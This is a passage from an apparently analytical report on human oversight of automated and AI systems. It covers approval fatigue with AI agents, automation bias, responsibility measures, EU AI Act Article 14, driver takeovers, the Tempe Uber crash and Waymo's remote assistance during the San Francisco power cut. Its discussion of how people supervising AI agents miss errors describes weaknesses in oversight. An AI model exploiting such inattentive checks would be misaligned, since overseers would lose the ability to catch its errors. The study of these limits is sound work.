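Monitoring a screen tires people, and approving recommendations is more active but also becomes monotonous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. Users have to keep giving an agent permission to continue, and they gradually stop paying attention to what they are permitting. They also have to judge whether the agent's steps are safe while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces material faster than they can read it.

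People either trust the AI too much and miss its errors, or trust it too little and ignore it. Wäfler and colleagues expect people to ignore it when they must take responsibility for decisions they can't follow, which seems a sensible reaction. Telling people what the AI can't do only partly helps, because they have to take that information on trust too. Wäfler and colleagues want people to find the system's limits themselves by trying it out.

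But Wäfler and colleagues also list an advisory arrangement as one form of good collaboration. In it, the AI makes suggestions and people check them, provided they can follow how the AI arrived at them. Approving AI recommendations can therefore be a leftover role or a well-designed one, depending on whether the person has a realistic chance of noticing when a recommendation is wrong.

The white paper gives arguments but no new measurements. Toni Wäfler also co-wrote the papers by Mussi and colleagues and by Dettling and colleagues, so the three don't independently confirm one another. Dettling and colleagues present a design method they haven't yet tested.

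### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

A related worry is that an AI system's errors become harder to spot as the system improves. Wäfler and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that AI's mistakes are very hard to recognise and that AI becomes more opaque as it keeps learning. The worry is plausible because people who rarely see an error stop expecting one, and the errors that remain after years of improvement are likely to be the ones that look right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or its citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

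It isn't inevitable, though. Engineers can also improve how a system reports its uncertainty, and a checker with reliable confidence scores knows which recommendations to examine most closely.

Even if the worry is justified, fewer errors may still get through, as with the machine that engineers improved until it failed only once a year. When a person has to approve recommendations, the total harm also depends on how often the checker turns a good one into a bad one. In this invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, and the checker turns 1% of the good ones into bad ones. The figures are rounded.

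| AI's errors | Share the checker catches | Errors that get through | Good recommendations spoiled | Total bad decisions | Total without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 30 | 9 | 39 | 100 |
| 40 | 40% | 24 | 10 | 34 | 40 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 | 10 | 18 | 10 |

The checker becomes much worse at catching errors, but the total still falls by more than half. A checker can't miss more errors than the AI makes, so once the AI makes fewer than 30, fewer get through than in the top row, even if the checker catches none of them. Even if better AI makes errors harder to spot, that can still be a poor reason to prefer worse AI.

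In the bottom row, the checker removes two errors and adds 10, so the organisation would make fewer bad decisions without the checker. Whether it should drop the checker depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an AI error that gets through does 10 times as much harm as a spoiled recommendation. With the checker, the harm is 8 × 10 + 10 = 90 units. Without the checker, it is 10 × 10 = 100 units, so the checker is worth having.

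Independent signalling on the railway limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, which weakens the case for having a person approve every recommendation. The case is stronger on a power grid, where one bad decision can overload other lines.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Wäfler and colleagues explain that a recommendation can cause this bias by directing people's attention and leading them to look for reasons that support it. Once people have settled on the recommendation, they find it hard to question.

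*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment published in 2023 in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The experiment does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. The EDPS also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but often followed the tool. That alone doesn't establish bias, because an ideal checker will agree 95% of the time with a tool that is right 95% of the time. To find bias, somebody has to count how often people followed the tool when it was wrong.

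Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that experienced programmers also take shortcuts when they supervise AI coding agents. The programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts are reasonable when they save time and usually work, which also makes them hard to give up.

### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

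Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform them, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, as approving a recommendation does. Combinations did relatively better at creating content.

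The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and the average covers very different tasks. But the pattern counts against having people approve AI recommendations as a long-term arrangement. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and involving a person tended to lower performance on tasks where the AI was better. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues likewise noted in 2025 that researchers had rarely observed a team outperforming both the person and the AI working alone, although their own two experiments illustrate how one can.

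Research on reliable automation also suggests that human intervention can do harm. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that people and machines together did better in routine operation when machines did more of the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues support human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), but acknowledge that it can introduce its own errors and biases. A person can also slow the system down without improving its decisions. For example, the grid operator who has eight minutes may spend all of them confirming a correct recommendation.

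These results don't settle whether organisations should remove the checker. Most of the experiments measure average performance, but an organisation may accept a slightly worse average to avoid a few disasters, as in the example where AI errors did 10 times as much harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By their standard, a person who stops one dangerous action a year may be worth having, even if that person also spoils a few harmless ones. The employer would have to show that the checker does prevent such harm, and average accuracy isn't enough to show that.

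### The moral crumple zone

An employer may keep a person in the approval role even if the person doesn't improve the decisions, because somebody has to answer for them. That person may then be blamed when the automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

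Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and hit her. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that the driver became a "liability sponge" for a badly designed system.

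The driver was partly to blame, because the job was to watch the road, not television. But people predictably get distracted when they supervise a machine that seldom needs help. Anyone who designs such a job shares responsibility for that distraction, and blaming only the driver makes the company less likely to change the design.

Approval can make the person's position worse, because it leaves a record that they accepted the recommendation. Htin describes a bind for social workers who use software to predict risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is harmed, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. An approver who mainly wants to avoid blame will probably accept most recommendations, since a mistake is easier to defend when the software also made it.

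Some checkers don't have the authority to change anything. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades in England, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against scapegoating the people in them.

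It would also be a mistake to excuse every approver. Someone who has the time, information and authority to check a recommendation but accepts it without looking has done something wrong. Knowing how much influence an approver had helps distinguish those who are at fault from those who aren't.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, a person's duties, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens. Their ResQu model measures causal responsibility as the share of the variation in a system's actions that the machine's part in the process doesn't explain.

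When an AI system makes a recommendation and a person chooses the final action, the formula is

> person's share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the AI's recommendation. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two actions with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*,

> *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once we know what the AI recommended. If the person always accepts the recommendation, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the person's actions are unrelated to the recommendations, knowing the recommendations doesn't reduce the uncertainty and the share is 1, or 100%.

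Suppose the railway's software recommends holding a train in half of all cases and letting it go in the other half. The controller follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind.

1. The controller ends up holding the train half the time, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit.
2. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that the controller follows it and a 10% chance of the opposite. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is therefore −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, which is 0.47 bits.
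3. The controller's share is 0.47 / 1, or 47%.

| Recommendations the controller follows | Uncertainty that remains | Controller's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, no better than chance | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |

The formula gives a lot of weight to occasional departures from the software's recommendations, regardless of whether they were wise, which is why somebody who nearly always agrees with the software can have a share as high as 47%. A controller who rejected one recommendation in 10 at random would get the same 47%, while one who studied every recommendation and accepted them all because they were all correct would get 0%. The measure therefore describes influence but doesn't measure care or skill, which a court would also need to know about.

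Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assume an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is, uses all the information rationally and observes something the machine doesn't. The person's share depends mostly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets, which is measured as detection sensitivity. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. The person should rely on the machine in these cases, so a small share is a sign of good performance.

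The person's share is larger if the person and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. With a machine three times as sensitive, a big enough disagreement raises that share to between 40% and 50%, because the person has good reason to overrule the machine.

In the model, it also makes no difference whether a person has to approve each action or can only veto it, because the person has the final say either way. Douer and Meyer point out that this ignores time. In practice the difference could be large, because an operator who is distracted for eight minutes blocks the action under an approval rule but allows it under a veto rule.

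The railway could estimate a controller's share from just the recommendations and final actions in its own logs. It would have to repeat the estimate from time to time, because the model assumes that behaviour is stable, and the share will fall if a controller gradually loses interest. If the estimate is 8%, the railway would struggle to argue that the controller decides the order of trains. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may carry the legal responsibility while contributing very little.

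### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarizes these requirements in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must take place while the system is in use and suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The overseer must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output.

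The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must choose suitable oversight measures and either build them into the system or tell the deployer how to carry them out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

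Mitchell and colleagues write that the Act expects overseers to be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output when necessary. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that approval is only one of many forms of human involvement, and that the Act covers only some of them. An approval button is therefore only one way for a company to try to comply with Article 14, and possibly a poor one.

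These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requirements for the eight categories of use listed in Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The human oversight duties themselves haven't changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

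Mussi and colleagues note that the Act treats energy and mobility as high-risk sectors, although whether Article 14 covers a particular tool depends on what the tool does. Lauber-Rönsberg asks how to interpret an exception for systems that perform only a "preparatory task". Suppliers of recommendation software might want to claim this exception on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. But where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself, which is a good reason to resist the suppliers' argument.

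### Real control or an impossible task

Critics doubt that people can do the oversight Article 14 calls for. Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task people can't reliably perform is in effect demanding a breach of duty. One example is a hospital that buys software to find tumours doctors can't see, then asks doctors to verify its findings. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them. Mussi and colleagues, who want people to keep an active role, also call it an open question whether oversight is feasible.

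Defenders reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The railway controller who approves recommendations in 15 seconds has the power to stop a bad one, but doesn't have time to find out that it is bad. Sterz and colleagues also hold that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible for what happens and have fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer can't consistently hold a person responsible for a system while saying that person had no real chance to control it.

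Gaube and colleagues add that one person doesn't have to do all the overseeing. Somebody can check individual outputs while engineers look for patterns across many cases and compliance staff make sure that problems lead to changes. This answers part of the criticism, because an engineer who compares a whole winter's recommendations could discover that the software handles snow badly, even if a controller who sees one odd recommendation in heavy snow may think nothing of it. But the engineer will find this out only after the trains have run, so reviewing past cases can't replace somebody who must stop a dangerous action in time.

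The wording of the law is more defensible than the critics suggest. It puts the main burden on the provider, so if no trained person could oversee a system effectively, the natural conclusion is that the provider's system doesn't comply. The critics are more convincing about what companies are likely to do. The Act has few detailed rules on design, and naming an overseer is much cheaper than redesigning a system so that somebody can oversee it. Htin's own proposal addresses this by treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities.

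Some critics want stricter rules, but Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes mostly gave the EU more time. A company that agrees could still object more to vague duties than to demanding ones, since it can't tell in advance whether it has met a vague duty.

Lauber-Rönsberg says it is an open question when oversight counts as sufficiently effective. A provider could gather evidence about its own system by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator and giving trained staff the time they would have at work. It could then report how many wrong recommendations they catch and how many good ones they wrongly override. Article 14 doesn't set a pass mark for such a test, so the provider and the deployer would have to choose one and defend it.

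## Planning for sudden handovers in automated driving

The driver of an automated car may have been reading for half an hour when the car needs help within seconds, whereas people who approve recommendations are usually at their desks, expecting the next one. If designers listed the functions of driving as the railway planners did, the Leftover Principle would assign the driver the row "take over when the automation can't continue". But the list would have no column for how long the driver has to respond, or for how many requests arrive at once, which matters when a few remote workers help a whole fleet.

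### Conditional automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0, manual driving, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. Hirose sets out the definitions. The middle levels leave people with very different jobs:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road and responds to whatever the car misses |
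| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions, and deals with its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions last |

Level 3 is close to a pure case of the Leftover Principle. Engineers have automated all of the driving except the fallback, the task of getting the car out of trouble when the automation fails or reaches its limits. The driver gets this task because the car can't do it, yet most drivers lack the training of a pilot or a control-room operator.

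A driver who receives a request has to do four things:

1. Notice it and look at the road.
2. Understand what is wrong.
3. Decide what to do.
4. Steer or brake.

Understanding the situation is probably the hardest part of a takeover to hurry. If the car requests a takeover while approaching roadworks in heavy rain on a road with worn lane markings, any of the three could be the reason, and a driver who can't tell which may hesitate. Takeover time usually means the time from the request until the driver takes control. People can grab the wheel before they understand what is happening, so a short takeover time doesn't guarantee a good takeover.

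The time a car allows for a driver to take over is its time budget, which might be ten seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes a takeover in real traffic earlier on the same trip. The test car's operator took control three seconds after an alert. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 200 feet in three seconds and 660 feet in ten. A ten-second budget looks generous by comparison, but this was only one takeover, by a trained operator whose job was to watch the road.

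Average times can also mislead. Hirose cites Eriksson and Stanton, who reviewed 25 studies of response times, ran their own experiment and concluded that a mean or median is not enough. Suppose drivers take four seconds on average to respond, but 2% of responses take longer than the ten seconds available. If a manufacturer's cars make a million takeover requests a year, drivers will respond too late to 20,000 of them. A designer therefore needs to know how slow the slowest drivers are, and what the car does if nobody responds.

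Liang, in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets*, proposes adjusting the time allowed for a takeover to the driver and the situation. This should work well when the car can foresee the problem, such as the end of the motorway section it can handle. It can't give the driver more time when a load falls off the truck in front. Sato, in slides on takeover time, still lists as future work testing whether drivers accept takeovers in real conditions and studying how everyday use of automation affects their attitude to taking over.

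Hirose reports that Inagaki and Sheridan showed mathematically that a driver at Level 3 could fail to respond to a request to take over, so the car might need to brake or steer by itself. They concluded that developers shouldn't aim for Level 3 as SAE defines it. A car that can brake or steer when the driver doesn't respond has taken over part of the fallback, the driver's one remaining task.

### Hirose's simulation of a takeover

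Hirose also simulated a takeover at Level 3, using the method from the steel study. The model has nine functions, including watching traffic, watching the car's display, understanding the situation, planning the next action and taking evasive action. At the start, the car is driving while the driver reads or uses a phone. The score for available time then drops from 100 to zero. The car issues an alert some steps later, and the driver takes over some time after that.

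Hirose compared three kinds of alert and varied the timing of both the alert and the takeover:

| What the alert does | Early alert and takeover | Late alert and takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the driver look at the road and the display | Quick recovery | Recovery, but sometimes only after about 80 steps |
| Explains what is wrong | Quick recovery | No recovery |
| Tells the driver what to do | Quick recovery | No recovery |

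"Early" means before about step 5. In a further test without any takeover, the disturbance died down within 60 steps when the alert made the driver look, and in about 700 steps when the alert explained the problem.

Hirose concludes that drivers have to stay aware of the road even when the car does nearly all the driving, and suggests a display that gives them a continuous sense that "everything is going well" or "something is wrong". Having to stay aware removes much of the appeal of Level 3, because it returns drivers to something like the Level 2 role of monitoring, which people do badly when little happens.

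The result depends heavily on how Hirose built the model. When the alert explains the problem or gives an instruction, the functions for watching the traffic and the display stay off, so the simulated driver acts without ever looking up. A real driver who hears "stopped truck ahead" will probably look at the road, and a real car could give all three kinds of help at once. No drivers took part in the study, the simulation's steps don't correspond to seconds, and Hirose had to choose many of the settings, as in the steel model. The simulation gives engineers a good reason to test whether their alerts make drivers look up, but they can't use it to work out how many seconds to allow.

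### What the operator in Tempe had to do

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 was a test vehicle, not a Level 3 car, and its operator was supposed to watch the road the whole time. Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet.

The automated driving system's data and the video from inside the car give an unusually exact record of the handover:

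| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
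| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path across the road. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, they relied on the operator to deal with a real emergency. The car warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, although she had needed three seconds to respond to a routine alert earlier in the trip. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

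Uber had also removed two layers of protection. It had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and it switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

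The remaining operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cameras that could have revealed such behaviour, but it rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so a person could have done this task. But Uber had not taken adequate steps to make sure that the operator would still be attentive on the 74th trip.

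The investigators, who determine probable cause but do not assign blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone as the probable cause. As contributing factors they listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency, all of which they attributed to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* recounts that prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the operator. Critics see this as a moral crumple zone, and what Uber had removed supports their view.

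Afterwards, Uber strengthened the operator's role and automated more of the emergency response. It put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, and let its own system brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe.

### Remote help for robotaxis

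A robotaxi has no driver to take over. When its software needs help choosing how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer these requests but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car's software can use or reject their answers. This reverses the usual approval role, in which a person accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation.

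The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey surveyed seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all of them said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. But a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Some companies also give remote staff more control. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that some of its US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training.

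One remote worker can help many cars because each needs help only occasionally. The average number of workers busy at any time is

> cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 cars and each request takes one minute to answer:

| Situation | Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Workers busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 500 | About 8 |
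| Citywide disruption | 6 | 6,000 | 100 |

The company needs more than eight workers on an ordinary day because requests sometimes bunch up by chance. If the cars need help independently of one another, 15 workers are enough about 99% of the time. A manager who looked at a year of such days could easily conclude that 15 was a safe number.

A citywide disruption affects all the cars at once. Suppose each car now drives for ten minutes between requests and waits where it is until somebody answers. The 15 workers can answer 15 requests a minute, but at first 100 a minute arrive. After ten minutes, more than half the fleet is standing still. The queue stops growing when only 150 cars are moving, since those produce 15 requests a minute. The other 850 are stationary, and each request takes nearly an hour to clear, although answering it takes only a minute.

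In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At the disruption rate in the example, 3,000 cars would need 300 workers. The real request rate is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation surged and created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

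The timing fits the example. In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic lights began to fail around noon and that its cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

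The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the affected area.

Serious stoppages can do a lot of harm even when they are a small share of the total. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city reported that a disabled Waymo car had held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Stopping new trips didn't clear the cars already stuck in the road, and the others still had to get back through junctions left dark by the power cut. The city acknowledges that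 its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That seems broadly right, but the two are hard to separate because the software's threshold for requesting help determined how much work reached the remote staff. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and it had not adjusted the threshold to the number of cars. An analysis from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote worker who deals with each car separately may not be able to free any of them.

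Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

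### A car that can stop by itself

The events in Tempe and San Francisco both support the case for automating more. In Tempe, automatic braking would probably have saved the pedestrian's life. In San Francisco, cars that needed less confirmation would have caused less congestion. The same argument applies to Level 3 automation. If the car can bring itself to a safe stop, nobody has to wake up, understand the problem and act within ten seconds.

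Engineers call such a stop a minimal risk condition. Many robotaxis try to reach one, typically by pulling over, when they can't contact remote staff in time. A disaster can prevent that contact. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

When a car can stop safely by itself, a person no longer has to take over within a few seconds, but many cars can still need help at once. A stop that protects the passengers can also endanger other people. One robotaxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but several can block an ambulance, and someone then has to move them urgently. Designers therefore have to specify where a car may stop, how long it may stay there and what happens if hundreds stop together.

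Even with cars that stop reliably, people still have to:

- answer questions the software can't resolve
- help passengers and deal with collisions
- notice that many cars have the same problem, and decide when to suspend the service
- talk to police, firefighters and ambulance crews
- fetch cars that can't move

Some of this work fell to people who had never agreed to do it. San Francisco firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking access to the substation fire. Waymo and city officials agree that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its cars. To remove the cars itself, Waymo would need enough field staff for the worst evening of the year, who would have much less to do on other evenings.

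## Choosing a different rule and designing the human role first

The jobs of Waymo's field staff and of the fictional railway controller both consist of whatever the machines can't do. To avoid creating such a job, a designer can choose a different rule for dividing the work, or design the human role first and then look for machine functions that fit it. Researchers have proposed many ways of doing this since 1951, but have tried few of them in real workplaces.

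### The comparison rule

The list that Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951 contains 11 statements, six about people and five about machines. De Winter and Dodou reprint it in full. The entries include:

| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Repetitive, routine tasks |
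| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning inductively | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgment | Doing many different things at once |

Jordan, an early critic of the comparison rule, accepted the facts in lists of what people and machines do best, but objected in 1963 that the two are complementary, not comparable. To compare them, a designer has to describe human work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed or precision. But once the designer has described a function that exactly, engineers can generally build a machine that does it better, and then "we do not really need him any more". On this view, a designer who keeps making comparisons will gradually design people out of the system, even though the rule looks kinder to them than the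 Leftover Principle because they keep whatever they do best.

Fitts saw the same difficulty. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it at least as well. He also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou reply that comparing people with machines doesn't reduce them to machines, because the list credits people with abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as judgment and inductive reasoning. That answer was reasonable in 2011, but it is weaker now that engineers can train a system to do such work without describing how people do it.

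De Winter and Dodou mainly defend the list as a good scientific theory. It is simple, applies to many kinds of work, and matches what engineers do, which is to automate routine tasks and leave diagnosis and planning to people. They add that designers can't use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong. This is a fair complaint, because an engineer with a deadline needs an answer. But they treat the list as an explanation of how engineers have already divided work, and say it isn't meant to guide engineering decisions. Even if the list describes engineers' habits very well, that isn't a reason to adopt those habits.

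A designer who does use the comparison rule as a guide will run into two practical problems. First, the rule ignores workload and fatigue. Inagaki imagines ten tasks that a person does better than a machine. The person can handle one easily and perhaps two at once, but with three or four will start to neglect some. It would then make sense to give a task to the machine even though the machine is worse at it, which the rule doesn't allow. The second problem, which Bainbridge raised, is supervision. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* that the rule can leave people supervising a process they couldn't control well enough themselves.

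At the railway desk, the comparison rule might change nothing. If controllers choose an acceptable order of trains in 94 cases out of 100 and the software does so in 96, the function goes to the software under both rules, and the controller still has seven empty hours. The rules differ only when a machine is good enough but a person is better. As software improves, there will be fewer such functions, so switching to the comparison rule may only delay leaving people with the same leftover role.

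### Changing the division during operation

Inagaki addresses these problems by letting the division of work change over time. When a person and a machine can both perform a function, they can take turns at it. The designer then has to decide what triggers a change and who has the authority to make it.

The trigger can be an event, such as an engine failure, or a measurement of the person's workload or accuracy. It can also be a timetable, as with the short periods of manual control that Bainbridge suggested. Measuring workload is difficult. De Winter and Dodou describe a system that estimates a driver's workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and holds back messages from the car's other systems when the estimate is high. They doubt that its calculations would be valid outside a laboratory, where many other things affect drivers.

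If the person has the authority to change who does what, they always know who is in control, but they have to decide whether to ask for help just when they are busiest. If the machine has that authority, it can still act when the person is overloaded or unconscious. For example, a car can brake when its driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. An intermediate option is for the machine to propose a change and wait for the person to agree, but this doesn't work if the person is unconscious.

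Any change of control can leave people mistaken about who is doing what, as happened to the pilots who crashed at San Francisco in 2013. Even when everybody knows the division, one party's work can interfere with the other's. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, describe a pilot who steers by hand while the automation controls the throttle. When the automation changes the speed, the aircraft's nose rises or drops, and the pilot has to correct it. They warn that changing the division during operation makes the work less predictable. One remedy they mention is for designers to define a small set of divisions in advance, like a sports team's plays.

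Suppose the railway tries this. A controller who needs four minutes to decide the order of the trains can make at most 15 such decisions an hour. The planners let the software take over when more than 12 come up in an hour, and return the work when the number falls below 12. On an evening when the number moves between 11 and 13, control keeps switching. A train may sit at a signal because the controller thinks the software is handling it. The planners could reduce the confusion by returning control only when the number falls below six, and by leaving each decision with the controller or the software, depending on which started it.

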